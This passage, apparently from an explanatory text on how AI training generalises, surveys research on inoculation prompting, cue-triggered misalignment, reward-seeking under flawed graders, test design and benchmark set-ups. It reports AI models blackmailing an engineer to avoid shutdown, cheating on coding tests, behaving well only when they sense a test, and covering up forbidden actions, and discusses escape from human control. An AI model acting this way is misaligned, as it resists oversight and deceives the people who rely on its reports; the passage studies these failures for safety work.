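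Their simplest experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did both when answering unrelated questions. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompts instead included an instruction to capitalise, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

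The instruction doesn't rule out the unwanted policy. "Always speak Spanish" fits the new training data as well as "speak Spanish when told to", because every prompt contains the instruction. The instruction instead changes which policy is closer to the model's starting point.

The linear model from the corridor shows how this could work. Suppose one feature is present in every conversation, another is present only when the prompt asks for Spanish, and both have size 1. The original model already follows instructions, so the first feature's weight starts at 0 and the second's at 0.9. The target output is 1. When the training prompts include the instruction to use Spanish, the output starts at 0.9, and gradient descent splits the missing 0.1 equally between the two weights. After training, the output without the instruction is only 0.05. If the training prompts had not contained the instruction,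 the first weight would have had to rise to 1.

Tan and colleagues similarly argue that their instructions work by making the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. To test this, they taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice". After this training, the sentence worked as an inoculation against capitals, which it had not done before. Prompts unrelated to the trait did not work. In the linear model, even a meaningless prompt would halve the effect if it had a feature of size 1, so the linear model matches real models only roughly.

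The same technique limits emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave on other subjects. Tan and colleagues tested it on three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploited flaws in their grading, and expressions of eccentric tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three. When prompted without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction accounts for the apparent malice in the data but leaves the narrow habit unchanged.

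Nevan Wichers and colleagues developed the technique independently in 2025. They applied it, among other things, to programs that pass the visible tests without solving the problem, by asking for such programs in the training prompts. They found that instructions tended to work better if they drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The same pattern holds in the linear model, where a starting weight of 0.5 on the instruction would leave an output of 0.25 when the instruction is removed, and a starting weight of 0.9 would leave 0.05.

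Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its own models. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when these models cheated on coding tasks in training, inoculation reduced the resulting wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though the models kept cheating.

### Misbehaviour that remains behind a cue

The model may keep misbehaving when the instruction is present if nothing in the data penalises it for doing so. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested for this after inoculation and after two other common remedies, which are mixing harmless data with the harmful data and training on harmless data afterwards. In each case, models that gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions gave more when the questions resembled the harmful training data.

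For the mixing experiments, they used poisonous fish recipes among harmless recipes for other dishes, and insecure code among ordinary helpful conversations.

| Model and harmful share of the data | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | The user is bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
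| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | The same | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | The same | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The first row gives the result for one question, and the others are averages over eight. A model trained on nine parts insecure code to one part ordinary conversation looked almost harmless on the usual test because the harmless data had taught it in which contexts to behave well. The same thing happened in the bird experiments, where examples with modern names taught the model to associate the 19th-century style with the name Michael.

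Further training on harmless data did not remove the effect either. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control experiment in which users in the training data say they want insecure code for educational purposes. This explanation had seemed to prevent broad misalignment. But GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, apparently because the explanation had become a cue for misaligned behaviour.

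After inoculation, the misbehaviour returned when the model was given the inoculation instruction, innocent instructions of a similar form, or even some with the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own answers or including written reasoning in the data usually weakened the effect, but neither eliminated it. Both methods are closer to how Anthropic used inoculation, so the worst results may not carry over to its models.

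*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce internal activations closer to those that the inoculation instruction produces. This explains how an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger, since a network may represent "you are evil" and "you are not evil" in similar ways. Developers can also use this similarity to rank prompts before testing them.

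The remedies still help if the cue is rare in use, and they often reduce misbehaviour even when the cue is present. But a developer who tests only on the standard questions can't tell whether a remedy removed the behaviour or made it conditional on the cue.

### Giving the reasons for an action

Inoculation supplies a harmless explanation for a bad example, and developers can also supply the reasons behind a good one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had reported a year earlier, in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

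One remedy is to train on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary of the work, reports that this training reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%.

The persona account suggests why giving reasons in training responses matters. A decent assistant would refuse to blackmail anyone, but so would a model that had noticed it was being tested, or one that had only learned to avoid threatening emails. Fewer policies would produce a response that also weighs the engineer's interests and explains why the threat would be wrong. However, a model can learn to write such reasoning without behaving differently elsewhere, so a low blackmail score on the same test is only limited evidence of how it will behave on other inputs.

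In a second dataset, which resembled the test less, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never under threat. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on a separate automated audit, where a good result was less likely to mean that the model had merely learned to recognise the test.

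Training on Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, also reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas by more than a factor of three. The stories were unrelated to those dilemmas. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than comparing datasets.

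### Rewarding good conduct in realistic conversations

OpenAI tried a similar idea with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training on artificial conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered twelve fields, including medicine, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots brightened before a visit in 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. The grader had a list of what a good answer should contain, such as a way to reverse the update.

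These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was ordinary. A second model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

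The most informative version used only conversations about health. It improved scores on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, 14 of them significantly. On impossible coding tasks, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so the model still cheated often. Jagadeesh and colleagues had not initially expected training on health to help with tasks like these.

To test whether the conversations or the rewards made the difference, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good conduct improved on seven. New inputs alone were not enough, because a policy that was helpful but not especially careful or truthful would still have done well on them under the ordinary rewards. It would have lost reward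 only when the grader checked for those traits.

It was also harder to make the trained model behave badly. A prompt that told the models to give bad medical advice reduced the ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally. Fine-tuning on harmful medical answers also affected the trained model less, but that comparison was with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

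It is less clear how far the new tests were from the training data. The subjects and graders were new, but the desired conduct often was not, because many of the tests measure honesty, deception or cheating, which the fifteen traits cover directly. There is also little sign that good conduct is a single property. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but too low to predict much about a model's score on one test from its score on another.

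OpenAI did not release its data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and used it to train gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, for 100 steps of 512 answers each. This reproduced the main results. The model improved in fields held out of training, did better on alignment tests and resisted harmful persona prompts. The effects were much weaker on two newer open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data wasn't good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. The second would be less worrying, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

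### Does alignment training generalise?

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is less optimistic than such results might suggest. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is not a measurement, but it draws on the team's experience investigating what goes wrong in use. Lindsey mentions models that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

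Other work at the same company suggests the opposite. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for remedies for ten alignment failures, one at a time. Each agent proposed training methods, tried them on a target model in runs of about half an hour on a single chip, and used the results of safety tests to keep improving them. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures, including on tests that the agents had not used. But those tests measured the same failure that the method was built to remove, and generalising from one test of deception to another is easier than generalising to an unforeseen kind of misbehaviour.

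The judgements are compatible if training carries over well to new questions and less well to new kinds of activity. Some evidence for this comes from adding documents that describe good behaviour by AI systems to a late stage of pretraining. When OpenAI repeated an outside study of this approach with larger models, the benefit on multiple-choice questions and in conversation survived long reinforcement learning, but it did not extend uniformly to tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Jagadeesh and colleagues' averages could hide the same unevenness, because a model can gain an average of nine points across 53 tests and still fail in the one setting where failure would cause serious harm.

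A developer's new training examples should therefore include the activity that causes concern, with tools, long tasks and pressure to finish, as well as conversations on many subjects. *Teaching Claude Why* also found that training in a broader set of safety-relevant environments improved generalisation.

### When no gradable input separates the policies

Adding more varied training inputs rules out an unwanted policy only if that policy loses reward on at least one of them. Someone has to be able to produce that input and correctly grade the policy's behaviour on it. If the unwanted policy scores as well as the intended one on every input that anyone can grade, both will still fit the training data no matter how much is added.

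Reward-seeking is the clearest example. Højmark and colleagues studied a late version of o3 that was usually honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Training on thousands of extra honesty tasks with reliable graders would mostly reward a model like this.

Unreliable graders make the problem worse because they reward an unwanted policy more than the intended one. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong answer in 1% of tasks. A policy that does what the developer wants earns an average reward of 0.99, and one that does what the grader rewards earns 1. Training on a hundred times as many tasks with the same grader leaves the difference at 0.01, and the longer run may give training enough time to shift from the first policy to the second.

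Work that is too difficult to check raises the same problem. A developer can grade a program by running it and a calculation by its answer, but may have no way to grade a plan whose results will take ten years to appear. A policy that gives correct answers when they can be checked and merely convincing ones when they can't would fit every graded example. Dubiński and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour depend on cues of this sort, and whether a task looks checkable is not an especially obscure cue.

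Developers can sometimes widen the range of tasks they can grade. They can use questions that look open to the model but whose answers they already know, or forecasts that can be checked next month. They can also audit a few answers carefully to catch what routine grading misses, provided the model can't tell which answers will be audited. Where none of this is possible, they can influence only the model's starting point for reinforcement learning, through the character that earlier training gives it and how often it already behaves as intended.

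Some inputs can't be added to training. For example, no one can safely give a model real control of a power station to see whether it misuses that control. A simulation can replace the real situation only if the model treats the two the same way, and a policy that behaves well in simulations and badly elsewhere will get a perfect score in every simulation.

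## Testing a policy on inputs unlike its training

A developer can test a policy on inputs left out of training. But the common practice of holding back a random tenth of the data doesn't test generalisation to unfamiliar inputs, because every kind of input in that tenth also occurs in the rest. For example, a policy that follows the exit would get a perfect score on a random tenth of the original corridor levels.

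### Building the test

The developer lists the features that may differ in use, then keeps some values of a feature, or some combinations of values, entirely out of training. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, with a robot arm that handles blocks and cups. In training, the table was 1 or 3 inches above a reference height, and the test added a height of 2 inches. The training camera was behind the scene or to its right, and the test added a position between the two. The training objects were in the bottom-left or top-right quarter of the table, so left always went with bottom and right with top. The other two quarters separate these features, just as the unseen corridor levels separate the coin from the exit.

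Three heights, three camera positions and four quarters make 36 conditions, and training covered at most 8 of them. In 16 of the other 28, only one feature is new, so a failure there suggests that feature is the cause. The remaining 12 combine two or more new features and show whether the changes hurt performance more in combination than individually.

A lower score in a new condition may only mean that the condition is harder. One robot did much worse at a height of 1 inch than at 3 inches, although it had equal numbers of demonstrations at both. To check, a developer can train a second policy on data that includes the new condition. If the second policy does well there, the first did poorly because its training left that condition out.

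Next, the developer builds distinguishing inputs for each rival policy on the list. In the corridor, the two unseen levels are enough, because no two of the four fitting policies act alike on both. The developer should test several copies trained with different seeds, since copies that act alike on familiar inputs can act differently on the distinguishing ones.

The last step is to score competence and goal separately. Suppose two agents each play 100 levels, each a longer corridor with obstacles and with the coin and exit at opposite ends.

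| Agent | Reached the coin first | Reached the exit first | Reached neither | Reached either | Share of those that went to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 65 | 5 | 95% | 32% |
| B | 30 | 5 | 65 | 35% | 86% |

Both agents fetch 30 coins. A is skilled but usually heads for the exit, while B is clumsy but usually heads for the coin. The last column can be misleading if the route to the coin is harder, because an agent that often gets stuck on that route will seem to prefer the exit. Testing the agent on levels with only a coin or only an exit shows how well it can reach each one.

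### How much a clean record proves

If a policy fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it passes $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. After 300 trials without a failure, the largest failure rate that would still give such a record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The bound after $n$ trials without a failure is close to $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. A bound of one in a million requires about three million such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

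Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 levels, and the policy does the same thing on every attempt at a level, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. If the coin and the exit are apart in one level in 1,000, a random sample of 300 levels contains no such level 74% of the time, so an exit follower would probably get a perfect score. Its failure rate on that distribution is below 1%, but the result doesn't bound its failure rate on levels where the coin and the exit are usually apart. If the developer instead draws all 300 levels from those in which they are apart, the exit follower fails on the first level.

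The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If ten seeds all produce a good policy, up to 26% of runs could still produce a bad one, however many trials each policy has passed.

### Predicting unfamiliar scores from familiar ones

Tests on unfamiliar inputs are expensive, so developers would like to predict the results from scores they already have. They can often do this for image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on images from another source.

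In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. When the new images came from CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the standard CIFAR-10 dataset, the line explained 99.7% of the variation between models. For satellite photographs from later years, with each model scored on the region where it did worst, the line explained 98.4%. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind only moved it along the line.

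The line appears after both accuracies go through $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Miller and colleagues explain it with an idealised case in which inputs from two classes are spread evenly around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma\|\theta\|)$. In the new data, the mean is $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation is $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

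$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero and the rest is a straight line. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, models that are 90% and 99% accurate on familiar inputs are about 82% and 95% accurate on the new ones.

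The formula also implies that the line should fail when the change in the data is related to the differences between the models, because the last term is then not small. Separating the coin from the exit is such a change, because it alters the very feature on which the policies that fit the training data differ. All four policies score perfectly on the familiar levels, but their scores range from 0 to 1 on levels where the coin and exit are separated.

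Miller and colleagues found a real case like this in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. The spread remained large after Miller's team averaged ten runs of each model. McCoy's BERT copies are another exception, since their scores were nearly equal on familiar sentence pairs but very different on word-order swaps.

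Pretraining on other data can also move a model off the line relating accuracy on familiar inputs to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, because that data may contain information about the change in inputs. This happened with photographs from wildlife cameras but not with the satellite images. In 2024 Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on familiar inputs do worse on unfamiliar ones.

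Finding the line normally requires labels for the new inputs, but in 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate it for neural networks without them. When the networks' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and measuring agreement needs no labels. For example, suppose pairs that agree on 90% of familiar inputs agree on 82% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of familiar inputs agree on 72% of new ones. The slope after the $\Phi^{-1}$ transformation is then about 0.76, and a network with 95% accuracy on familiar inputs should have about 88% on new ones.

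Rahul Saxena and colleagues extended the method to fine-tuned language models in 2024. It worked best when the copies started with different random values in their final layer. But no version of it can detect a mistake that all the copies share. For example, ten exit followers agree in every level, and their agreement would suggest that they are all nearly perfect.

### Agents in games they have not seen

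Agents that explore and learn during a test need a different kind of test from classifiers. The best-known such test is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a collection of puzzle games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press any of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

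The designers tried to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. In practice, they considered two games too similar if they could find a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people completed on first sight. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The 110 private ones are harder and deliberately use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

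The score rewards learning from few actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, it scores

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapted one. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,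 2026) gives results for later models.

| Model | Released | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list omits the set-up, but its figures for the other three models match those from the adapted set-up.

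In July, OpenAI investigated how the ARC-AGI-3 test set-up affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

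The set-up determines how much of its own past the system can still observe, so the same weights implement different policies in the two set-ups. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard set-up, depending on how much reasoning it did, but never below 96.7% with the adapted one. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a set-up that deletes it is unfamiliar to them. Some of the lost score is probably due to this unfamiliarity, and some is due to how well a model takes notes.

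Scores are comparable only when the set-up is the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made this point about the 99.9% score. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the private games with the standard set-up, so the like-for-like score rose to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large improvement. Anyone forecasting how an agent will behave in a product should test it with the memory and tools it will have there.

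A set-up can also contain its designer's knowledge of the games. In one early test, a hand-built set-up raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more general system built for the benchmark, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model and no internet access. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about a particular game went into its context or those files.

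These results are strong evidence that current models can work out the rules of small unfamiliar worlds. With the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the games are deterministic and have fixed ways to win, and the agent's instructions are to win. A perfect score therefore measures competence, and is little evidence of which goal an agent would pursue when winning differs from what the designer intended.

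### Choosing which condition to try next

A policy can be tested on thousands of games overnight, but tests on a real robot are slower. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 trials to cover every usable combination of conditions in three tasks, and each trial took about a minute, including the time to rearrange the scene. They then used the recorded results to find out how few trials would have been enough.

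The method fits a statistical model that predicts the robot's score in every condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It starts with 30 random trials, then repeatedly picks a condition, runs a trial there and refits the model with the result. The most effective version trains several small networks on the results so far and picks a condition where each network's prediction has low uncertainty but the predictions differ. For example, if one network predicts a score of 0 and another a score of 2, both with low uncertainty, a trial will show which is wrong. A trial would be less informative where every network predicts anything from 0 to 2, because the outcome there may just be noisy.

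With a budget of 100 trials, active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The difference was larger, 50 to 65 trials, on a measure that also rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty. Liao and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying recorded trials, a method that assumes the robot would do the same thing each time.

The fitted models also accurately predicted scores in conditions missing from the demonstrations. Moving the object to a new quarter lowered scores the most, followed by the new camera position and then the new table height. That ranking depends on the size of each change, which was about 6 inches for the object, 2.5 feet for the camera and 1 inch for the table. The effects of two changes roughly added up, so testing each change alone would have predicted most of their combined effect. This would not work for a policy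 that fails only on a particular combination of changes.

Active testing doesn't choose trials at random, so the $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to them. A developer who wants that bound has to run a separate set of random trials. Extra demonstrations in the conditions with the lowest scores were no more useful than extra demonstrations elsewhere.

The scores recorded how far the robot got, for example whether it approached, touched or lifted the block. A robot that picked up the wrong object would score about as badly as one that missed. If the experimenters also recorded which object the robot went for, they could use the same method to look for conditions in which the robot's choice is most uncertain.

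### Inputs that are less new than they look

Language models are pretrained on so much text that a supposedly new test may not be new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed a sign of this when it tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, whose puzzles are grids of coloured cells. The prompt gave the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or the colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code of the published puzzles.

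Developers can train a model for secret test puzzles if those puzzles resemble public ones. They can have a model write similar puzzles, check its solutions with a program, train on the correct ones, and repeat this until the training data contains millions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it, so it made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones.

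Developers can also write test questions after the training data's cutoff date, or base them on invented facts. They can also compare scores on an old test with scores on a new one of equal difficulty. A much lower score on the new test suggests that the old questions were familiar. Any such test becomes less useful as its contents spread. ARC Prize plans to release a successor to ARC-AGI-3 in early 2027.

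A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to judge which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate only for inputs it takes to be tests.

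Experimenters can make tests more realistic, for instance by starting from real conversations, and measure whether the model can still tell the tests from real use. They can also change what the model believes through fine-tuning, as in the paired test for reward-seeking, so that the prompt need not reveal what they are looking for.

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activations on inputs that look like tests and on similar inputs that don't. They extract a direction from the difference, much as Li and colleagues did for misalignment, and suppress it while the model acts. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The method can fail if the model represents the idea of a test in some other way, and suppressing a direction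 may damage other abilities.

### Behaviour that has to be right the first time

Inputs that are too dangerous to use in training are also too dangerous to use in a test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI system that has a real chance of escaping human control if it tries. If safety depends on the system choosing not to try, the direct test would be to give it the opportunity, but if it escaped, the loss of control could be permanent. So developers have to infer its behaviour from safe inputs, and they can't correct the method after a failure and try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

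Testers can use fake opportunities to misbehave in place of real ones, but a small number of even good fakes can miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose a system can't tell fake opportunities from real ones and misbehaves at random in 1% of both. A test with twenty expensive fakes would have only an 18% chance of revealing this. If the system then meets 500 real opportunities, it will almost certainly misbehave in at least one.

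Other inputs would be safe to test, but testers can't produce them yet. A system might act differently once someone has cured cancer or broken a widely used code, and nobody can give it convincing evidence of that today. Carlsmith adds that fewer inputs are safe to test on more capable systems, since a system that is good at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations.

He also gives reasons why the problem may be manageable. People trust a close friend not to kill them, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity, and the moon landing worked on the first attempt. A system has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every imaginable one. A flaw in training that teaches a system to cheat on tasks does not necessarily teach it to seize power.

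The analogies to trusting a friend and to the moon landing are weaker than the other points. Trust in a friend draws on long experience of how people treat their friends, and there is no such experience with a new kind of system. The moon landing's engineers could test most components separately, and observing the rocket did not change how it behaved. Carlsmith accepts that the problem would be much harder if systems were working against their developers.

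His main reply is that developers can study AI behaviour far more thoroughly than psychologists can study people. They can run a system on many different safe inputs, repeat each one with small changes, and see how different kinds of training alter the results. They can also study smaller versions of the same step. For example, they could develop a method using only low-stakes tasks, then check whether its predictions hold on higher-stakes tasks that are still safe to test. Several successes would support using the method for the next step, though the step to real danger could still introduce something absent from the earlier ones.

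Evidence from a model's internals can help because it does not depend on the model acting on its tendencies. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on models that Anthropic researchers had trained, for an earlier study, to misbehave when a cue appeared. They recorded the models' activations on simple pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the activations as a direction. How far an activation lay along this direction predicted almost perfectly whether the model was about to misbehave, although the statements never mentioned the cue.

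A detector like this can run while people use the system and stop an action before it takes effect, so nobody has to provoke the dangerous behaviour beforehand. But the system in this experiment was deliberately trained to behave badly, which may have made the behaviour easier to detect than a tendency that arose by itself. Developers can also test the detector only on safe inputs, so the detector, like the policy, has to generalise to dangerous ones.
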